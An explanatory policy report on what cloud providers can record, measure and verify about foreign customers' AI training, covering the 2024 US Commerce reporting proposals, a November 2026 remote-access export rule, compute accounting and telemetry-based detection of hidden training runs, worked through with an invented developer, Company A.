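# What Cloud Providers Can Verify About Customers' AI Training, Red-Teaming and Breaches

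## Cloud providers, AI developers and what each can see

A cloud provider rents out computing hardware on which customers run their own software. Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models rent from these providers because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips at once, and few companies can afford to buy, power and cool that many. Governments have begun to treat the providers as a possible source of information about these developers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American providers verify who their foreign customers are and report those who train large AI models. Governments are also interested in how a developer trained its model, how it tested the model for dangerous abilities, and whether anyone has stolen it. How much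 of this a provider can know depends on which parts of the rented system it controls.

The AI models discussed in this report consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers, so anyone who copies a model's finished weights has the model. During training, a program processes a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The developer can then deploy the model, which means running it to answer users' requests. Training and deployment both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of these operations. Red-teaming is deliberate testing of a model for dangerous abilities or for failures of its safeguards, for example by trying to extract instructions for a weapon. A breach is unauthorised access to systems, code or weights.

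### How a developer rents computing power

An AI data centre holds thousands of servers, each a computer with several AI chips. Fast network links join the servers into a cluster, so thousands of chips can work on one job. A developer reserves part or all of a cluster, connects to it remotely and loads its own programs and data. The developer pays mainly for time. Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ*, for example, gives the billing unit for AI machines as one chip for one hour.

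Cost is the main reason AI developers rent computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reported that the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and called it impractical for most developers to build and run their own data centres. Some of the largest developers do so anyway, and others have exclusive partnerships with one cloud provider.

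This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. Under the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, in *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, the customer can run any software and controls the operating systems, storage and applications, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides responsibility in much the same way. Amazon manages everything from the buildings up to the software that divides a server into separate virtual computers, and the customer manages the operating system, applications and data on each virtual computer. Microsoft says that under every type of service, the customer is responsible for data, accounts, the devices that connect to the system, and decisions about who gets access.

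Cloud providers and their customers also divide responsibility for security. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what providers could do for regulators, makes the provider responsible for guards and locks, up-to-date hardware, firewalls, and keeping customers' systems separate. The customer trains its own staff and sets their permissions. A thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password therefore enters through a part of the system that the customer manages.

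Owning the hardware does not by itself let a provider read what is on it. Developers keep training data and model weights in cloud storage, as the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, notes, so their most valuable files may sit on the provider's disks. Encryption and access controls restrict what the provider's staff can read. AWS says that, on its current virtual servers, none of its staff can log in to the host machine or read a customer's memory or encrypted storage. Engineers do maintenance through a limited set of commands, and the system logs each use. When they cannot diagnose a fault that way, they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. AWS concedes that this is less convenient but considers the trade-off worthwhile. It built these servers to prevent the kind of access it would need if a regulator asked it to look inside a customer's machine.

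### Bare metal, virtual machines and managed services

Providers sell several kinds of rental, and the customer's choice changes what the provider can see.

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor on a physical server to divide the server's resources among virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The provider may be able to take measurements from the hypervisor, but everything inside a virtual machine belongs to the customer.

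In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole physical server. Oracle installs no hypervisor or other software of its own on these servers. It gets its figures for processor and memory use from a small program that runs in the server's operating system. Oracle's ready-made system images include this program, but customers who bring their own image have to install it by hand, and those with something to hide have no reason to. The provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues point out, and it can measure each server's power draw without running software on it.

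Customers who rent whole servers do not always run the operating system themselves, however. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, offers managed clusters in which it maintains the operating system and chip drivers on every server, monitors the hardware and removes failing servers from use. The customer runs its jobs and manages its data. A developer that installs its own system image on servers rented from Oracle could therefore leave quite a different amount of evidence from one that rents identical chips in a CoreWeave managed cluster. A regulator would need to know who runs the operating system, because the term "bare metal" in a contract does not establish this.

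Managed training services give the provider still more information. To start a job on Amazon SageMaker, a customer submits a request in the format that AWS's *CreateTrainingJob* specifies. The request can include the package of training code, the location of the input data, up to 100 settings for the training process, the number and type of machines, a time limit and the place to save the finished model. The customer also has to give the service permission to fetch the code, read the data and write logs. AWS therefore gets a structured description of the job, which a bare-metal provider would lack. But parts of that description are only the customer's claims, because the settings are free text and a customer who supplies its own code can write code that ignores them.

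### Why regulators look to providers

Computing power is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects, and *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that governments can detect large numbers of them, count them and keep them from particular users, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Few firms can supply a cluster big enough for the most advanced models, and each of those firms has only a few customers who need one. A provider can also suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export, as Egan and Heim observed.

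Without information from cloud providers, a government depends largely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. The provider is at least a second party to the transaction, although some providers are also developers or close partners of one.

### Company A

Company A, an invented example, is a foreign developer that rents 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from a US provider for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. If the chips average about a third of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the rental allows roughly 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold for large models at that figure. A regulator would have questions about such a customer, and the information needed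 to answer them is initially split between the provider and the developer.

| Question about Company A | Who has the answer at the start |
|---|---|
| Who is it, and who owns it? | Company A; the provider has whatever the company entered when it opened the account |
| How many chips did it rent, and for how long? | The provider, from its bookings and bills |
| Did it train a model, and how large was the run? | Company A; the provider has measurements that bear on the answer |
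| What data and methods did it use? | Company A |
| Did it red-team the model, and with what results? | Company A, and any outside testers it hired |
| Has anyone stolen the weights? | Possibly nobody but the thief |

### Four ways to have a fact

A provider can learn a fact about Company A by recording it directly, inferring it from measurements, hearing it from the customer, or receiving proof of it.

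Bookings and bills are records in this sense. The provider's own systems produce them in the ordinary course of business, and Heim and colleagues judge them very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. However, Oracle keeps charging for most of its AI machines while they are stopped, until the customer gives them up. On those terms, a bill for 40,000 chips over 90 days would show what Company A reserved, but not how much work the chips did.

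The provider has to infer what the reserved chips are doing from telemetry, meaning measurements of hardware use such as power draw and network traffic. If all 40,000 chips run under a fairly constant load for weeks and exchange little data with the internet, Company A is probably training a model, since a chatbot service would need constant traffic to and from its users. Any such inference is only probable. A customer can also disguise the pattern, though this usually makes the job slower or less efficient.

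Customers can also make declarations, which are statements about their own work. Company A might write that it trained a language model on licensed text, or that nobody has copied its weights. Declarations are easy to collect and can cover any subject, including those on which the provider has no other evidence, but they are only as reliable as the customer making them.

The main technique meant to remove that dependence is attestation, which AWS describes as a way to prove cryptographically, to any party, that only trusted software is running on a machine. The H100 has a protected area in which code and data stay hidden from the provider. In principle, this could let Company A prove that it ran a particular test on its model and got a particular result, without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such methods in commercial use. Even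 with better engineering, a valid attestation would be good evidence that a certain program ran on certain chips, but no evidence that the test was demanding or that Company A did not run a harder test elsewhere and get a worse result.

A provider can store a customer's statement without verifying it. Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping, which is collecting and storing information, from verification, which requires the provider to check something. Even Company A's name and address, which the provider has on file from the first day, are only what somebody typed into a form, and customers can fake much of what they enter there. The provider starts to verify these details when it compares them with evidence from another source, such as an official company register.

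A provider can check some declarations this way by comparing them with its measurements. Suppose Company A states that it used the cluster to train ten small models, none of them large enough to report. If all 40,000 chips exchanged data as a single job for 80 of the 90 days, the statement is false or needs a good deal of explaining. If the measurements fit the statement, that is useful to know, but the provider still does not know which models Company A trained or on what data.

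The provider has nothing to check other declarations against. If Company A states that its red team found no dangerous abilities, the provider's bills and power readings can't show whether that is true. The provider can pass the statement on to a government, but it can vouch only that Company A made it.

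## The information governments have asked for

The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for cloud providers grew out of two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them, so the order directed the department to make providers verify who their foreign customers are. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, added the requirement to report the training of large models that could help with cyberattacks.

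The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, wrote the proposal to apply to any American person or company that rents out computing infrastructure, whether as virtual machines, bare metal or managed services. American resellers, which rent cloud capacity and then rent it to others, also counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not. The bureau estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure is high because it includes every telecommunications reseller in the census, most of which do not sell cloud services.

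### Who the customer is

Section 7.302 of the proposal deals with customer identification. Before opening an account for Company A, the provider would have to obtain:

- its business name, and any other names it trades under
- its principal place of business, the country under whose laws it exists, and the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means and source of payment, such as a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
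- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider's own systems record the internet addresses and the payments. Company A supplies the rest, and the provider would have to check enough of it to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. It could use documents, other methods or both. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome.

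This would have been more than most providers were used to collecting. When the department consulted the industry in 2021, commenters reported that providers normally required an email address and a payment method but had no common set of questions for new customers. Some commenters also expected identity checks to fail because malicious users know how to get around them. That objection is serious where anyone can open a small account with a stolen card. It is weaker for a customer renting 40,000 chips, which must negotiate and pay for a large contract, although such a customer can still rent through a shell company.

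The questions about ownership are meant to expose shell companies. Under the proposal, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. If five people each owned a fifth of Company A, none would reach 25 percent, and the provider would have to decide whether any of them had substantial control. The bureau asked for comments on how to define "substantial control."

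### When a provider would have to report training

Section 7.308 covers the training report. It applies to "covered transactions", which are dealings by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that result, or could result, in the training of a covered model. A transaction that starts outside the rule can come under it later if changes to the arrangements make such training possible.

The definition of a covered model draws on Executive Order 14110's description of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of weights and performs well at tasks that pose serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A provider cannot see most of this from outside the customer's machines. The bureau planned to publish separate technical conditions for which models counted, and suggested that the computing power used in training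 might be one of them. A provider could check a computing threshold against its own bookings. If the conditions had included the number of weights or the type of data, the provider would usually have had to ask the customer.

A provider would have to report once it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The bureau took this term from US export rules. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that it covers not only certainty but also awareness of a high probability that something is the case or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's conduct, such as consciously disregarding facts or deliberately avoiding learning them. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* calls such conduct wilful blindness. Company A's provider could not protect itself by telling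 its sales staff never to ask what the chips were for.

The bureau illustrated the trigger with four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement with an American provider to train a model whose specifications meet the technical conditions. The transaction is covered.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. The transaction is covered.
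- An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The model falls outside the conditions at first, but changes during training give the American company reason to believe that it will meet them. The transaction becomes covered.
- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign client on machines housed in a building that a third company owns. The company doing the training has to report, and the owner of the building does not.

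In all four examples, the American company has learned something about the model or the client's plans. In the last two, it does the training itself. None covers a customer like Company A, which might rent bare-metal servers and say nothing about its plans.

The rule can be read in two ways for such a customer. Read literally, it requires the provider to report any transaction that it knows *could* result in the training of a covered model. Company A's provider knows that it has rented out enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the technical conditions consisted of that number alone, the provider would have to report the rental even if Company A said it was simulating the weather. This reading would produce reports about many customers who train nothing of interest. On a narrower reading, which fits the examples better, the provider would also need some sign that Company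 A meant to train a model. That would give customers a reason not to disclose their plans.

The bureau expected providers to look for such signs. According to the text copied in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and proposals, providers would have to describe to the department each year the tools they used to detect covered training runs. But the bureau asked commenters which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, so it had evidently not settled how detection would work.

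A provider could get an exemption from the identity rules by running an approved programme against abuse of its services. The exemption did not cover reports on AI training.

### Deadlines

The first report would be due within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction, or of the provider's learning that one had taken place. Transactions are defined to include proposed exchanges as well as completed ones, so the 15 days could start before Company A had used any chips. If Company A signed its contract a month before the rental began, and the provider already knew what the chips were for, the report would be due about two weeks before training could start. The provider would then have its bookings and whatever Company A had told it, but no power readings or network measurements from the job.

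If the provider instead worked out on day 40 of the rental that a covered run was under way, it would have until day 55 to report it. By then it could support its report with measurements, but almost two-thirds of the 90 days would have passed.

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would report to the American provider, also within 15 days, and the provider would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. A provider that discovered an error in a report would have 15 days to correct it. The bureau could send follow-up questions about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

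### What the report would contain

The report would repeat the identity details, add the location the training request came from, and describe the training run. Company A's provider would have much more evidence for some fields than for others.

| Field | What Company A's provider would have |
|---|---|
| Estimated number of operations | An upper limit, from its bookings; the planned total only from Company A |
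| Expected start and completion dates | The dates of the rental; the dates of the run only from Company A |
| Training practices | On bare-metal servers, little beyond the type of hardware |
| Policies for storing and protecting model weights | Its own policies; Company A's only on request |
| Breaches in the last four years | Incidents that it detected on its own systems; others only from Company A |

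The field on training practices has a drafting error. Providers were to give information on those practices, including "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which makes no sense as written. The bureau probably meant "the model of the primary AI accelerators used in the training run", since "accelerator" is a common name for an AI chip. The provider could answer "Nvidia H100" from its inventory. If the bureau wanted to know which AI model Company A was training, the provider would have to ask Company A. The chip or AI model is only one item under "training practices", which the proposal does not define. The term could also cover the source of the data, the training method or the treatment of dangerous material, and the provider could not learn any of these from bills or power readings.

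The field on protecting weights does not specify whose policies the provider should describe. Because the provider and Company A share responsibility for security, a full answer would describe both sets of policies. Written policies are also weak evidence of security, since companies do not always follow them.

For breaches, the provider would list any cyberattack or insider incident in the past four years that led to unauthorised access to weights or source code, or to "other damages of major concern". The field does not specify whose incidents count either. If it means Company A's, a 90-day rental covers about 6 percent of that period. For the rest, Company A may have kept its weights with another cloud company, in its own data centre or on an employee's laptop.

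These fields go well beyond what Executive Order 14110 required of providers. The order set a minimum of two facts, the identity of the foreign person and the existence of the training run, and let the department add others. In explaining the reporting duty, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed only those two and asked what else it should require, but the text of its rule also includes questions about training practices, weights and breaches. Some of these resemble the order's separate questions for developers, and the bureau may have copied them without considering whether a provider could answer them.

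A provider had to respond to every field in the report, and whoever filed it had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete". The civil penalty for a violation could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Company A's rental would cost about $173 million, and the maximum civil penalty would be about $346 million. Under the proposal, wilful violations could also lead to criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

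A careful provider might try to limit this risk by attributing the claim to its customer. "Company A states that nobody has stolen its weights" is true even if Company A is lying. It is unclear from the proposal whether the bureau would accept such an answer as complete. The proposal prohibits false statements made to the department "indirectly through any other person", so a customer that lied to its provider for the report might itself be breaking the rule. A customer's declaration therefore carries somewhat more weight than an ordinary statement to a supplier, although American officials could find it hard to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no assets in the United States.

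### Red-team results

Section 7.308 contains no field for red-team results because it comes from the part of Executive Order 14110 that dealt with cloud providers and their foreign customers. Another part directed the department to collect information from the developers of dual-use foundation models, including their training activities, their ownership and protection of the weights, and their red-team test results.

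In September 2024, the bureau turned the developers' part into a second proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Every quarter, developers would notify the bureau of relevant work they had done or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which developers would have 30 days to answer. It wanted to know whether red-teaming had shown that a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

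Cloud providers had a smaller part in this second proposal. Any company with a large enough computing cluster would have to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, but the company would not have to report on its customers' tests.

In January 2024 the bureau had already sent a mandatory survey on the order's questions directly to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. According to the Federal Register notice, the bureau collected information this way, so it could question developers without going through their cloud companies.

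That route applied to American companies, however, because the September proposal was addressed to "covered U.S. persons". Company A is foreign. Unless it had an American branch or subsidiary that came under the September proposal, neither proposal would cover its red-team results. Its provider would have to report on it but would not be asked about red-teaming.

A follow-up question under the January proposal might have closed this gap, since dangerous abilities in a foreign model are a risk of concern to national security. But the provider would have had 15 days to get the results from Company A and pass them on, half the time the September proposal gave American developers to describe their own tests.

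The division is also odd for breaches. The order's list for developers covers the measures they take to protect weights and includes a general category for other safety and security information, but it does not mention past thefts. The explicit question about them, which covers four years, is in the proposal for cloud providers, who are less likely to know the answer.

### What became of the proposals

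President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect the training reports and developers' quarterly reports. He did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he had signed himself, so the instruction to verify foreign customers' identities remained.

In March 2025, AGORA still listed the January 2024 proposal as neither enacted nor finalised. The department does not appear to have finalised either proposal since. Proposed rules are not binding, whether or not the department has formally withdrawn them, so Company A's provider has no duty to report anything under section 7.308.

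### The remote-access rule of November 2026

More recent American rules focus on who is using advanced chips. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the export-control system to the cloud customers of foreign data centres.

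Until then, American export law had largely treated selling a chip and renting out its computing power as separate matters. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The bureau reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

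The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on November 19. Under its new section 744.24, anyone who has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre serving certain companies needs a licence to export them or transfer them abroad. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies only if the data centre gives such companies access to a significant volume of computing power. Officials decide applications case by case.

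Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's power, is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Company A's 40,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 53 times the threshold.

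TPP measures speed, whereas the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 was a total number of operations. At the working speed assumed for Company A, 760 H100s would need about 13 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore covers much smaller customers than that threshold did, but only if they come from the listed countries. It is also easier for providers to apply, because they can count their chips without estimating how heavily a customer uses them.

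According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

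Whoever exports or transfers the chips, rather than the cloud customer, must apply for the licence at the time of shipment. If a data centre abroad starts serving such a customer later, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the licence. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, but Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

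For Company A, the result depends on where its chips are and where its parent company is. If the American provider serves it from a data centre in Japan, section 744.24 requires a licence if Company A's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai but not if the headquarters are in Paris, even if Company A is training the same model. If the chips are in Texas, the rule seems not to apply wherever the parent is, because nobody has exported the chips and the bureau describes the rule as covering overseas data centres.

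Data centres, exporters and chip manufacturers have to investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions no duty to report how a customer trains its models, what its red team found or whether anyone has stolen its weights. Officials could raise these matters when they consider a licence application, but these matters do not determine whether a licence is needed.

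The licence requirement has one exception based on how the customer uses the chips. It does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad for product recommendations without a licence, but would need one to train a large language model on the same machines. An operator relying on this exception has to know what its customer uses the chips for, which it cannot determine from the location of the customer's headquarters or the number of chips.

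## What a provider records, measures and can infer

Cloud providers collect a lot of information about their customers' work, mostly to bill accurately and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues sorted it into five kinds: customer details, billing records, cluster telemetry, server telemetry, and the customer's own code and data. They drew on the privacy policies of six companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and smaller AI specialists such as Lambda Labs. They also interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

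Six interviews are a small sample. The privacy policies date from 2022 to 2024 and may have changed since, so a regulator should read the current terms before relying on any single item. The general pattern depends more on how rented machines work, and the technical documents of AWS and Oracle are consistent with it.

### Customer details and bills

The privacy policies cover names, email addresses, telephone numbers, government identity documents, bank accounts and tax numbers. They also cover the location, time zone, language and device type for each login. A policy lists everything a company might collect, so Company A's file may not contain all of it.

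Customers can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues mention a website that claimed to use neural networks to produce convincing photographs of fake identity cards, and suggest that forgers could make business documents the same way. The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents more than 270 American companies, repeated the objection commenters made in 2021 and added that state-supported hackers are the most likely to pass as Americans.

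Providers can investigate a very large customer more thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client or its owners. This would be too expensive for a student renting one chip, but affordable for a contract worth about $173 million. Even a perfect investigation would show who Company A is but not what it does with the chips.

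Billing records are much harder to falsify because the provider creates them. They list the type and number of machines and how long the customer had them. Providers typically charge for on-demand machines by the second or hour, and for reserved machines by the day or month. No major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating and metering machines, but each needs accurate ones to get paid.

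A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. The provider's map of that network shows which servers can exchange data, and therefore which could have worked on the same job. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. These records help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the job, and can serve as evidence in a breach.

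### Telemetry

Cluster telemetry consists mainly of power draw and traffic between servers. Providers already collect it to find faults and plan maintenance, and can do so even for bare-metal servers.

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 40,000 of them can draw 28 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. If the meters showed a small fraction of that for most of the 90 days, Company A would have left most of its chips idle. Power is a less reliable guide to how much work busy chips are doing, because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations. A provider can improve the estimate by calibrating it for each type of chip. Traffic records also show which servers exchange data, how much and when, and so which are working together.

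A customer can distort these measurements by changing how its job runs, but Heim and colleagues suggest that the lost efficiency could make many disguises too expensive for a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. A customer with a strong political or criminal motive might pay anyway.

Server telemetry is data collected inside the machines. It includes how busy each chip's processing cores are, how fast data moves through its memory, and counts of events, such as completed instructions, from the chip's performance counters. Some providers collect some of this data, but it is difficult to get from bare-metal servers unless the provider runs the operating system, as CoreWeave does on its managed clusters.

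The most useful counters separate operations by the precision of the numbers involved. AI programs commonly use low-precision numbers, with 16 or fewer bits, whereas most scientific computing needs higher precision, so these counters could help a provider recognise an AI job and count its operations. Heim and colleagues consider such close monitoring of individual customers unusual, and say that a provider's terms of service would need to explain it clearly. They also warn that some server measurements might expose details of the customer's data.

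### Code and data

Providers do not normally keep or inspect a customer's programs, training data or training settings. Their terms generally rule out access without the customer's permission, unless the provider needs access to maintain the service or the law requires it. With this material, a regulator could answer most of its questions about how Company A trained its model.

Training changes a model's weights, while answering users' requests does not. A provider that could observe repeated changes to the weights in memory would therefore have strong evidence of training. This measurement would not have to reveal the model, and a customer would find it hard to hide the changes without slowing the run. Heim and colleagues list it as a possible measurement but say that no provider can currently make it.

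### How many operations Company A used

Compute accounting is estimating how many operations a customer has used or could have used. The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation here means the chips' average speed as a share of their top speed. The H100's top speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Company A booked 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, so it could perform at most about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and only if every chip ran at top speed for the whole rental.

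Real training runs fall well below that ceiling because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The size of this gap determines whether Company A reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the revoked executive order.

| Average utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Position relative to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | About three times the threshold |
| 34% | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Just above |
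| 32.5% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | At the threshold |
| 20% | 6 × 10²⁵ | Well below |

Even at 34 percent, Company A would have to train for 86 of the 90 days to reach 10²⁶. If it spent ten days setting up the cluster and repairing faults, its total would fall to about 9.3 × 10²⁵, but the provider would bill it the same amount.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. But by the arithmetic used here, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough, or 60,000 for 57 days. A regulator who used the 60,000-chip estimate as a rule of thumb would wrongly conclude that Company A's cluster was too small to reach 10²⁶ operations.

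The ceiling also depends on the number format used in training, which booking records do not show. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if Company A trained entirely in 8-bit, its ceiling would rise to about 6.2 × 10²⁶ and it would pass the threshold at 16 percent utilisation.

Heim and colleagues call an estimate from bookings theoretical and one from hardware measurements empirical. Nvidia's standard utilisation reading can make an empirical estimate misleading. It measures the share of time in which a chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100 percent while performing a third of the operations it is capable of. Performance counters give a closer measure of the operations performed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that compute accounting would require meters on the chip for clock cycles or other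 signs of activity.

A count of Company A's operations would include failed runs, small experiments, tests of the finished model and any work for users, so even a perfect count would give only an upper limit on the size of its largest training run. For many customers, that is enough. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 90 days could not reach 10²⁶ operations even if it used 8-bit numbers at top speed, so the provider could rule out a run of that size from the bookings alone. Allocation records are also enough for the November 2026 rule on remote access, because its threshold of about 760 H100s does not depend on utilisation.

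A training total under 10²⁶ operations is also weaker evidence than it once was that a model is not among the most capable. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

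At 34 percent utilisation, Company A would pass 10²⁵ operations on the ninth day of its rental. Over the full 90 days, it would need to average only just over 3 percent to pass that mark, so the provider could be fairly confident that it had, even without detailed measurements. The uncertainty would instead concern smaller customers. About 3,800 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, and more companies can afford a cluster of that size, so providers would have more borderline cases to examine.

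### How a provider recognises a training run

Workload classification uses telemetry to infer what kind of job is running, without reading the customer's code or data. This is possible because training produces a distinctive pattern of chip activity. The chips first pass a batch of data through the model, then work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks, which creates a regular pattern in power draw and network traffic. A model answering users needs only the forward pass, and its load varies with demand.

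Heim and colleagues set out how a provider could turn these differences into a working system:

1. The provider lists the machines and cluster sizes it offers that are suitable for a very large training run. Most providers would have a short list.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on those machines and records the telemetry, labelling each record with the type of job. Providers with similar hardware could pool their records.
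3. It looks for measurements that separate the types. It can set simple limits by hand, such as a minimum number of chips under steady load, or train a machine-learning program to find patterns in the labelled records.
4. It verifies the identity of any customer who uses the listed machines and asks for a declaration of what the machines are for.
5. It compares the declaration with the program's classification. If they disagree, or the classification is uncertain, staff investigate.

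Company A would come under scrutiny at step four simply because of the size of its order. If it declared that it was running a chatbot, a steady load with little outside traffic would lead to an investigation at step five.

### What the experiments found

Early research used an academic cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offered researchers 3,430 labelled jobs using ten neural-network designs, with measurements such as processor use, memory use and temperature. Some jobs ran on several chips, so the experiments had more than 17,000 chip records. Heim and colleagues report that programs trained on this data could tell the ten designs apart with 95 percent accuracy.

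That result was promising, but a regulator mainly wants to know whether a job is training and how large it is, rather than which of ten known designs it uses. The researchers had also run most of the labelled jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, so the records were probably tidier than those of a commercial cloud.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be distinguished from other work using nine basic readings that Nvidia chips supply once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The experiments recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. The jobs included language-model training, chatbots, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

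The program distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2 percent accuracy, recognising 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other jobs. It worked almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty. A program trained on one data-centre chip was usually still more than 90 percent accurate on another, but programs trained on consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-centre hardware. A provider would therefore need to train its program on records from the kinds of chips it rents out.

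Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own program by disguising training as something else. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and improved the program in response. Its accuracy on types of disguise that were new to it averaged about 95 percent, but ranged from 43 to 87 percent on the most difficult jobs. A provider facing a determined, inventive customer should expect results closer to the lower range until it has seen the customer's method and retrained its program.

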